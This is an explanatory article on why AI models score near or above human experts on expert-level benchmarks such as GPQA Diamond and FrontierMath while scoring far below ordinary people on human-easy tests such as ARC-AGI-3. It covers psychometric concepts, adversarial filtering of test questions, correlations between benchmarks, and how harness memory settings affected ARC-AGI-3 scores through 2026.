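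Most of these tests also have a fixed goal and a known answer. ARC Prize acknowledges that the rules and goals of its games are closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. A manager deciding what a company should make next has no known answer to check against, and may not learn for years whether the decision was good. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

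The tests also leave out physical skill. Chollet set aside reflexes and control of the body as too specific for a test of general intelligence, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't reward quick reactions. A system could therefore score 100% on every test discussed here and still be unable to fold a shirt. Whether that counts against its generality depends on whether "any skill a human can" acquire includes physical skills.

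The omission of learning over months is more serious, because ARC was built to measure learning. An ARC-AGI-3 game lasts minutes and, by design, gives little help with the next one. A new employee, by contrast, accumulates small lessons about colleagues, customers and equipment, and by June can do things that were impossible in January. To measure that kind of learning in a machine, evaluators would have to give it the same job for half a year and compare its performance in the last month with its performance in the first.

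## Why can one system look close to human level on one test and far from it on the other?

In the summer of 2026, the same model scored above human specialists on one kind of test and far below the average person on the other. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's score on GPQA Diamond as 94.1%, compared with the 81.3% that specialists scored in their own fields. On ARC-AGI-3 the model scored 7.8%, while OpenAI put the average human tester at 48%. A better harness raised the model's score, but not to the human average.

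One system can look close to human level on one test and far from it on the other because different tasks are hard for people and machines, and test designers look for tasks on which the two differ.

### What a score says about a person

Suppose an arithmetic test has five questions, ranging from 7 + 5 to a long division. A pupil who can do the long division can almost certainly add 7 and 5. If every pupil who solved a question also solved all the easier ones, a score of 3 out of 5 would mean the pupil had solved the three easiest. Psychologists call such a set of questions a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman.

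Everyone who reads an exam result assumes that a person who can answer the hard questions can also answer the easy ones. This is only roughly true, because people make slips and have gaps in their knowledge, but we rely on it anyway. An employer who hires a chemist doesn't check that the chemist can read a bus timetable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, says we assume that anyone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about time or space. It adds that AI models routinely solve the harder problem and fail the easier one.

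If a test-taker doesn't find the questions hard in the same order people do, a score of 3 out of 5 could come from any of ten sets of correct answers. In three of them, the test-taker solves the long division but gets 7 + 5 wrong. The total is then much less useful for predicting what else the test-taker can do.

People who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones too, but this pattern is weaker across specialisms. A physicist who solves hard physics questions may fail easy ones in genetics. The pattern is most reliable within a subject, and from specialist skills to everyday ones.

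Questions that are harder for people are also harder for AI models on some tests, but not on others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) ranks questions by how likely a competent human expert is to answer them correctly. It assumes that improving models solve the easy questions first, until only those written by elite experts can separate the best systems. That is a fair description of exams such as MMLU, but not of ARC-AGI-2. The average person solved 60% of those puzzles, while language models without a reasoning phase scored 0% when the test came out, according to Epoch AI.

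### Questions that are harder for one group

When a question is unexpectedly hard for one group, exam designers call this differential item functioning, or DIF. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as test-takers from different groups having systematically different chances of answering a question correctly despite having the same underlying ability. A question therefore shows DIF only if the gap between groups is larger or smaller than their overall abilities would predict. Fifteen-year-olds will beat ten-year-olds on most maths questions, for example, but this alone is not DIF because the older group is better at maths overall.

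In the simplest case, the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b − d × g

*P* is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. One group has *g* = 0 and the other has *g* = 1, and *d* is the extra difficulty for the group with *g* = 1. If ability equals difficulty, a member of the group with *g* = 0 has a 50% chance. With *d* = 2, an equally able member of the other group has a 12% chance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* looked for difficulty shifts larger than 0.6, enough to lower a 50% chance to 35%.

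People and models could have the same total score but do well on different kinds of questions. Suppose a test contains 100 everyday puzzles and 100 science questions. People solve 90 of the puzzles and 30 of the science questions, while models solve 30 of the puzzles and 90 of the science questions. Both groups score 60%, even though models find the puzzles much harder than people do and the science questions much easier.

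Deciding what counts as equal ability in people and machines is difficult. If an analyst compares people and models with the same GPQA score, ARC puzzles will look much harder for the models. If the analyst matches them on ARC scores instead, GPQA questions will look much harder for the people. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows which group is more able overall. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can show where the two groups' profiles differ, but it requires a total score that favors neither group, and nobody has one for people and machines.

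Exam designers who find DIF then look for its cause. A maths question with difficult vocabulary may be harder for pupils still learning English, and the designer would normally rewrite it because the test isn't meant to measure vocabulary. The question can stay if the cause is the ability the test is meant to measure. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness was about the same distinction, since OpenAI blamed part of its model's difficulty on lost notes, while the test is meant to measure learning.

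### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting text. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought the average person was to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" rated 18, and a 16-letter anagram rated 97.

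Within almost every task, the models' accuracy fell as the items became harder for people. But the models also made mistakes on very easy items, and newer models did not reliably avoid them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe users who see a model add numbers of 50 digits or more and are then baffled when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92".

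Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. The difficulty ratings also came mostly from non-specialists' expectations, which may differ from how people actually perform.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used results from real students instead. The study gave 21 models about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. More than 300 medical students had tried each medical question. The study treated the models as a class of students, ranked the questions by how hard they were for that class, and compared this ranking with the one for real students.

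A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation here was 0.13 for the medical questions, about 0.3 for each of the two verbal tests and 0.39 for SAT maths.

Many questions that students found hard were easy for models, but the reverse was very rare. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than nine in ten models. In SAT maths the figure was 32%. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, most models failed between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the test.

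This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the two studies counted failures differently. Li and colleagues counted an easy question as a problem only if more than half of the 21 models failed it, so their count would miss one model's occasional failures. Exam questions are also more familiar to language models than unscrambling letters is. The newer result still shows that ordinary exams contain few questions that are easy for students and hard for models in general, so designers of human-easy tests have to look elsewhere.

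The low correlations overstate the disagreement somewhat. On 76% of the medical questions, more than nine in ten models answered correctly, so those questions hardly differ in difficulty for the models, and no ranking by human difficulty could match the models' results closely. The SAT data are coarse, since they sort questions only into easy, medium and hard.

Agreement between people and models was also modest in a word game. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times game Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a small set of letters. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and the models' miss rate was about 0.3 for four Qwen models, regardless of size, and just over 0.4 for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku.

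Even when models partly match how people rank questions by difficulty, they can be far from the human level. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models in place of students to try out new exam questions. In one attempt, the difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.90, on questions whose difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. Similarly, in grading, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that the short-answer questions on which human graders disagreed were not reliably the ones on which models had trouble matching human grades.

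Test designers also can't rely on models to predict which questions people will find hard. GPT-5 answered about 95% of Li and colleagues' questions correctly, but its predictions of how hard students would find them had an average rank correlation of only 0.34 with the measured difficulty. The older GPT-4.1 did better, at 0.44. A designer who wants tasks that are easy for people therefore still has to test them on people.

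Newer models still fail some questions that people find easy, even while answering others that people find much harder. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions models that advise the user to walk to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Its author compares these errors to human cognitive biases and thinks they are becoming harder to find. A test made up only of questions that cause such errors would not show that the errors had become rare.

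### How a filter turns a small gap into 100% against 0%

Suppose a designer collects 1,000 everyday tasks. People solve 95% of them and a model solves 90%. The model's failures are unrelated to people's, so people solve 95 of the 100 tasks it fails. If the designer keeps only those 95 tasks, people score 100% on the resulting test and the model scores 0%.

Later, a better model fails only 10 of the 1,000 tasks. The designer applies the same rule again and keeps about 10.

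| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed, out of 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Model's score on all tasks | 90% | 99% |
| People's score on all tasks | 95% | 95% |
| Tasks kept | 95 | about 10 |
| People's score on the kept tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Model's score on the kept tasks | 0% | 0% |

Failures fell tenfold, and the later model is better than people on the full collection. The filtered result is the same both times.

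The progress appears instead in the number of candidate tasks a designer has to try. To collect 100 tasks, the designer would have to try about 1,050 candidates against the earlier model and about 10,500 against the later one. If a benchmark published the number of candidates tried, readers would have some idea of how common the failures are, which they can't learn from the score alone.

A fixed set of tasks measures progress. If the later model's 10 failures were all among the earlier model's 100, the later model would score about 90% on the original 95 tasks. The score returns to zero only when the designer builds a new set, so a rise in scores on the same version of a test is better evidence about a model than a fall from one version to the next.

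The filter also depends on people and models finding different tasks hard. If they found exactly the same tasks hard, the earlier model's 100 failures would include all 50 tasks that people fail, and the filter would keep the other 50. The later model would fail only the 10 hardest tasks, which people fail too, so the filter would keep nothing. A designer can defeat a model that beats people overall only because the model fails some tasks that people find easy.

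Luck can widen the gap further. If the model failed the kept tasks through random slips, it would solve about 90% of them on a second attempt, whereas a stable weakness would make it fail them all again. Luck may also have raised the people's score of 100%, and a new group might score only 95%. Designers can check for this by running the model several times and testing new people on the final set.

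A chemistry study shows how strongly selection can affect a real score. In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models to rank different arrangements of a molecule's atoms by stability, given the atoms' positions. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 a random one and −1 a completely reversed one. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 across 3,802 pairs of arrangements.

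Hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions between parts of a molecule, usually make an arrangement more stable. In 90 of the pairs, about 2% of the total, the arrangement with more hydrogen bonds was the less stable one. Astra scored −0.72 on those. A test made only of these pairs would make a fairly accurate model look much worse than guessing. It wouldn't show how models do on a typical pair, but it would still be useful because it exposes their tendency to treat more hydrogen bonds as a sign of stability, a shortcut that fails on these pairs.

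### How a filter concentrates wrong answer keys

On expert-level tests, filtering out the questions a model gets right can also raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions, and 30 have a wrong official answer. A model's answers match the official ones on 900, so the designer drops those and keeps the 100 that seem too hard for it. If the model's answers differ from the official ones on all 30 flawed questions, all 30 are among the 100 kept, and the error rate rises from 3% to 30%.

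The 30 questions with wrong answer keys could all be easy. A capable model may answer one correctly, but its answer won't match the key, so the question looks hard. After filtering, even a perfect solver would normally score only 70%.

The problem gets worse as models improve:

share of wrong keys after filtering = 30 / (1,000 − answers that match the key)

With 950 matches, wrong keys make up 60% of the remaining questions. With 970, they make up all of them. The formula assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. If it made the same mistake as the question's writer on 15 of the 30 questions with wrong keys, a remaining set of 100 would contain 15 errors instead of 30.

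Human-easy tests have some protection against this. If a puzzle's key is wrong, people's correct answers won't match it, so the puzzle will usually fail the check that people can solve it. GPQA's specialists provide similar protection. A filter based only on failure has no such safeguard, so reviewers have to find the errors afterwards. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions before reviewing them, and later audits disputed many of its answers. This example can't show how many of the disputed answers resulted from filtering, since it is also easy to make mistakes when writing difficult questions.

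### Which benchmarks filter against models?

Of the main tests discussed here, Humanity's Last Exam has the clearest process for screening each question against leading language models. The others rely mostly on people's results or on designers' judgement about what is difficult for models.

| Benchmark | Check on people | Check on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert review of questions that pass the model check | Leading models must fail each question, with some allowance for lucky guesses |
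| GPQA Diamond | Specialists agree with the key; most outsiders fail | None for each question |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians write and vet the problems | No general rule that a model must fail each problem |
| GAIA | Two new annotators check each question | A search engine check for answers in plain view |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solve each puzzle | Removal of puzzles open to brute-force search |
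| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two people finish each game | Random play must not get past the tutorial |
| SimpleBench | Nine people answer some of the questions | Questions written to challenge models of the time |

The 100-to-0 example therefore applies most directly to Humanity's Last Exam, although that exam's filter depends only on how machines perform. Under ARC-AGI-3's checks, a particular language model's win is not a reason to remove a game, so the procedure doesn't force that model's score to zero.

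Test makers can also select whole task formats. The ARC Prize Foundation looks for kinds of task that are easy for people and hard for AI, which makes low early scores likely even if it never checks a model's result on any particular game. Publicity adds another filter. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks may attract attention when top models do badly on them. A new test on which every model scored 98% would probably get little notice.

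### Do the two kinds of score rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories.

These categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison doesn't separate human-easy tests from expert-level ones. A different analysis by Epoch AI comes closer, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. One such sum captured about half of the variation. In it, SimpleBench, a human-easy test, had a weight of 0.27, close to the weights of two expert-level tests, GPQA Diamond (0.30) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath (0.25).

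The study of molecules offers indirect evidence about ARC. Semakin and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with their accuracy on pairs that had equal numbers of hydrogen bonds. R², the share of variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was 0.83 for ARC-AGI-2, 0.70 for ARC-AGI-1 and 0.55 for GPQA Diamond. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that newer models are better at most things, without any special link between molecules and ARC's coloured grids.

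Two tests can both correlate with a third but correlate less with each other. R² is the square of the correlation, so the figures for ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.74. If the same models had taken all three tests, the correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and GPQA Diamond could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.95. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison also covers only 15 models.

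Factor analysis, a related method for inferring hidden abilities from a set of scores, also tends to produce one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used principal components on 19 models and found that a single component explained 90%. But its five benchmarks cover academic knowledge, mathematics and programming, and none is a human-easy test, so the result is weak evidence about whether ARC scores follow exam scores.

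Earlier studies had less uniform results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one in which Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models and found separate but related abilities for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In another, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation and a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

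The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such results depend too much on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. The range from 65.6% to 90% suggests that this criticism is fair. The blog also finds it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and also have "jagged" profiles, with strengths and weaknesses side by side. This objection is weaker, because factor analysis describes only how models differ from each other. If every model is good at chemistry and bad at puzzle games, they can all have the same jagged profile and still be ranked from weakest to strongest on a single scale.

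### Why might the scores rise together?

Part of the correlation comes from models improving over time. Suppose models get better at both chess and translation every year, for unrelated reasons. Models from 2019 to 2025 would then rank in almost the same order on both skills. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Comparing models released within a few months of each other is a stricter test of whether two skills are related.

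Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the remaining pattern. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it raises scores on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them together because customers want models that can do everything. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores.

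A smaller pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent explanation. After removing the common dimension, the analysis found a second one on which models good at operating software scored high and models good at vision and advanced mathematics scored low. The five highest-ranking models on it were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks. If one ability lay behind all the scores, that focus should have improved mathematics just as much. This is weak evidence, because the pattern was only borderline significant.

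If the deep explanation is right, making a model better at science should also raise its scores on puzzle games. If the contingent one is right, those scores can stay low until somebody works on puzzle games specifically.

### How can scores rise together and stay far apart?

A correlation between two tests measures how similarly they rank the models, or how closely the scores vary together, but not whether the scores are equally high. If every pupil in a class scored exactly 50 points lower in French than in history, the two sets of marks would be perfectly correlated.

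Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that makes this precise. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed the models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how steeply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on this method and now calculates it from both kinds of test, including ARC-AGI-2, SimpleBench, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

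Two hypothetical benchmarks both have α = 2. Difficulty here means difficulty for models, so the human-easy test can have a higher difficulty (4) than the expert-level test (2).

| Model's capability | Expert-level test | Human-easy test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 88% |

The five models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. But a model with a capability of 3 scores 88% on one test and 12% on the other. The ordinary correlation is only about 0.74, because scores on one test level off as scores on the other start to climb. Epoch AI uses rank correlations partly to avoid that effect.

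One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores. They caution that the scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have yet done well on them.

Real scores can be as far apart as those in the table, and the kind of test doesn't always explain the gap. The best scores in the August 2026 comparison of Indian and other models were 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The scores on GPQA Diamond, the expert-level test, and ARC-AGI-2, the older human-easy test, were less than two points apart, while those on the two human-easy tests were 62 points apart. The scores depended more on how recently designers had found a format that models failed than on whether people found it easy.

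People don't fit on this scale the way models do. Suppose the average person scores 12% on the invented expert-level test and 88% on the human-easy one. The first score implies a capability of 1 and the second a capability of 5. A model with a capability of 3 scores far above the person on the expert-level test and far below on the human-easy one, even though the formula describes every model perfectly.

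When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to Ho and colleagues' scale, with all the benchmarks included, the average person ranked as more capable than specialists. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which counted as difficult because models had done badly on them. Specialists had mostly taken hard science tests. After the missing scores were filled in with estimates, most of the specialist groups ranked above the average person, but the average person still ranked too high.

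For its main analysis, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including those where ordinary people had done best against AI systems, and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. On the remaining 30, the human groups scored in the expected order, with the average person at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54 and specialists at 2.54. GPT-5 scored above all three, at 2.81.

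## What happened to the two pictures between 2024 and 2026?

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored slightly above human specialists on GPQA Diamond but solved only about 3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the average person solved 60%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect on both kinds of test, missing one private problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath and scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Each row below gives one model's scores on both kinds of test, except the March 2026 row, which uses the leading model on each test.

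| Date | Expert-level test | Human-easy test |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview): 87.7% on GPQA Diamond | o3 (preview): 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| April 2025 | o3: 83.3% on GPQA Diamond | o3: about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1) | Best model: 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 94.1% on GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 |
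| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |

OpenAI ran o3 twice on ARC-AGI-1 and used far more computing power for the higher score. The version it released in April 2025 differed from the one it had tested in December, so the drop from 75.7% to 3% reflects a change of both model and test. The change of test probably mattered more, since ARC Prize reported in May 2025 that all the top models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2.

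OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the FrontierMath score to 98%. 李 (2026) gives the exact figure in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Some of the rise since March comes from Epoch AI's corrections to the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the first version, which had 19 faulty problems. Even with credit for all 19, it would have scored at most 77%.

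OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath cannot explain Astra's score either. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. Even after Epoch AI removed seven faulty problems from the tier, at least 13 of the 20 remained, and Astra failed at most one of them. This argument would fail only if Epoch AI had since shared the withheld problems.

SimpleBench scores rose more gradually, from 41.7% for o1-preview to 81.9% for Claude Fable. GPT-5's 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam dates from 2025 and GPT-4's 15% on GAIA from 2023, so both scores are poor guides to how current models perform.

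AI systems have also caught up with people faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. Chollet published the first version in 2019, and a model took five years to pass the average person's score of 64.2%. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. Nine months later a startup, Poetiq, scored 75% on its public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for less than $8 per puzzle, as The Decoder reported in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq had changed the prompt and the code around the model. ARC Prize (2025) named "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly checks and revises its own attempt, as the main development of that year. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and by September Astra had passed OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, even with the standard harness. These comparisons are approximate because the people and the models often played different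 sets of puzzles.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a famous proof and a score of 7.8%

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" and contrasted it with the model's good results in coding and mathematics.

The score also didn't fit Sol's results in other games. According to OpenAI, Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It had also beaten a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the cut-off date of Sol's training data.

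The ARC Prize Foundation had already analyzed 160 ARC-AGI-3 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. It attributed the failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. That analysis prompted OpenAI's researchers to examine Sol's runs. They too saw the model spend a long time on each move and make little progress, but they traced much of its confusion to the harness.

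One fault was that Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. If it worked out over several moves that one key rotated a blue shape, but did not record this in its notes, it might have to rediscover it.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 cells, or 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the record had room for about 42 frames, and fewer once it included notes. A late level can take people 50 moves, so the harness could delete the start of a level before Sol reached the end.

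OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level.

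News coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison is unsound because Sol's new score was for the public games, while official scores are for the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, its semi-private score would have been about 22%, lower than Opus 5's.

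### Chollet's reply

François Chollet replied that he ruled out any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's two settings were legitimate under this rule, and The Decoder took the reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

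Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He also said that the foundation and OpenAI had discussed at length how to test OpenAI's models, particularly with compaction.

His rule excludes harnesses such as Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, a model writes down a game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%.

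For those scores, the researchers reran any game that first scored below 80, with Sol at a higher effort setting or with Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8, and kept the better result. The foundation doesn't allow reruns in its official runs. The larger difference from the official runs is that people had worked out how a model should approach such games and built that approach into the harness.

In September, the foundation began reporting two scores for each model, one with the standard harness and one with the Provider Adapter. The adapter lets a model use its developer's memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation uses the first score to compare models under the same conditions and the second to measure how well each model does with the features its developer designed for it.

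### Astra with and without its memory

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
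| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra generally did much better with more reasoning when it used the standard harness, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came mostly from keeping a better record of the game.

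With the standard harness, the run without reasoning cost more ($49,791) than the run at maximum effort ($26,098), perhaps because weaker play needed more moves. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter also cut token use by 49%.

Astra partly made up for the standard harness by taking unusually good notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. In another, it wrote an ordered plan for lengthening and shortening parts of a mechanism. The foundation had seen other models take similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

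With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took about half as many moves per level as the median successful tester. The foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. If so, the very low scores of early 2026 came mainly from models failing to understand the games rather than playing them inefficiently.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). The foundation called the model a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the foundation defines it by the ability to learn. A score of 99.9% on puzzle games does not show that a model meets either definition.

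The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. This is a reasonable test of resourcefulness, because a capable system should be able to write itself adequate notes, but a less reasonable comparison with the human testers, who kept their memory throughout.

Astra's large gain on the puzzle games was not matched on every broad measure. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. The index combines nine tests, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. GPQA Diamond had little room left for improvement, but that does not explain the flat result on the other eight. A new model can therefore score eight times as high on a test that is easy for people, as Astra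 did with the standard harness, without improving on an index that includes two prominent expert-level tests.

### How much of the gap was ability?

Both the model and its memory changed between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%. Any estimate of how much each contributed depends on which change comes first in the calculation.

If the model changes first, the score rises by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness. Better memory then adds 37.2 points. If memory changes first, Sol's score on the semi-private games with memory can only be estimated. Using the same ratio as on the public games gives about 22.5%, a rise of 14.7 points, and changing the model then adds 77.4 points.

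| Order of the changes | Points from the model | Points from memory | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 54.9 | 37.2 | 60% |
| Memory first | 77.4 | 14.7 | 84% |

So the better model accounts for roughly 60% to 84% of the rise, and the test conditions account for the rest. This calculation assumes the standard harness worked much the same way in July and September. The model's share also includes the effect of any training OpenAI may have given Astra on similar games.

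The answer changes if Sol is compared with an average person instead of a perfect score. With the official harness, Sol scored 34.7 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the public games. The two settings recovered 25 of those points, so the test conditions accounted for about 72% of the gap.

Test conditions explain less about the scores of the March 2026 models. The best launch score was 0.5%, so tripling it would give only 1.5%. Better memory might have more than tripled the models' scores, but they would have needed about a hundredfold increase to match the average tester.

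Schema's score of 95.35% makes "ability" harder to define. Schema did not alter Sol itself, so Sol could evidently already write a program that described a game, test it and plan with it. But it had not played successfully with the official harness, where people had not arranged the work this way. Astra needed less direction. When ARC Prize let it write its own tools for a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added the rules of combat and the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Part of the progress between July and September may therefore be that a model began to organise its own work, which Schema's designers had to do for Sol.

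### The results of December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation published its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and Astra scored 70.3%. ARC Prize's leaderboard also gives Fable 5.2 a score of 97.7%, which must come from the adapter.

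| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The adapter scores are now too close to separate the models, so by that measure ARC-AGI-3 is saturated after about eight months. The standard scores still differ widely, but they may now mainly measure how well each model performs without its usual memory, since all three can solve nearly all the games when they have it. The ranking also changes with the set-up. Fable 5.2 is well ahead with the standard harness but slightly behind GPT-6.2 with the adapter.

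The foundation's separate prize competition requires entries to run offline, so they can't use a commercial model over the internet. Yi-Chia Chen won on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Chen's win was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams also passed the 85% threshold. The best ARC-AGI-3 entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and that test's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

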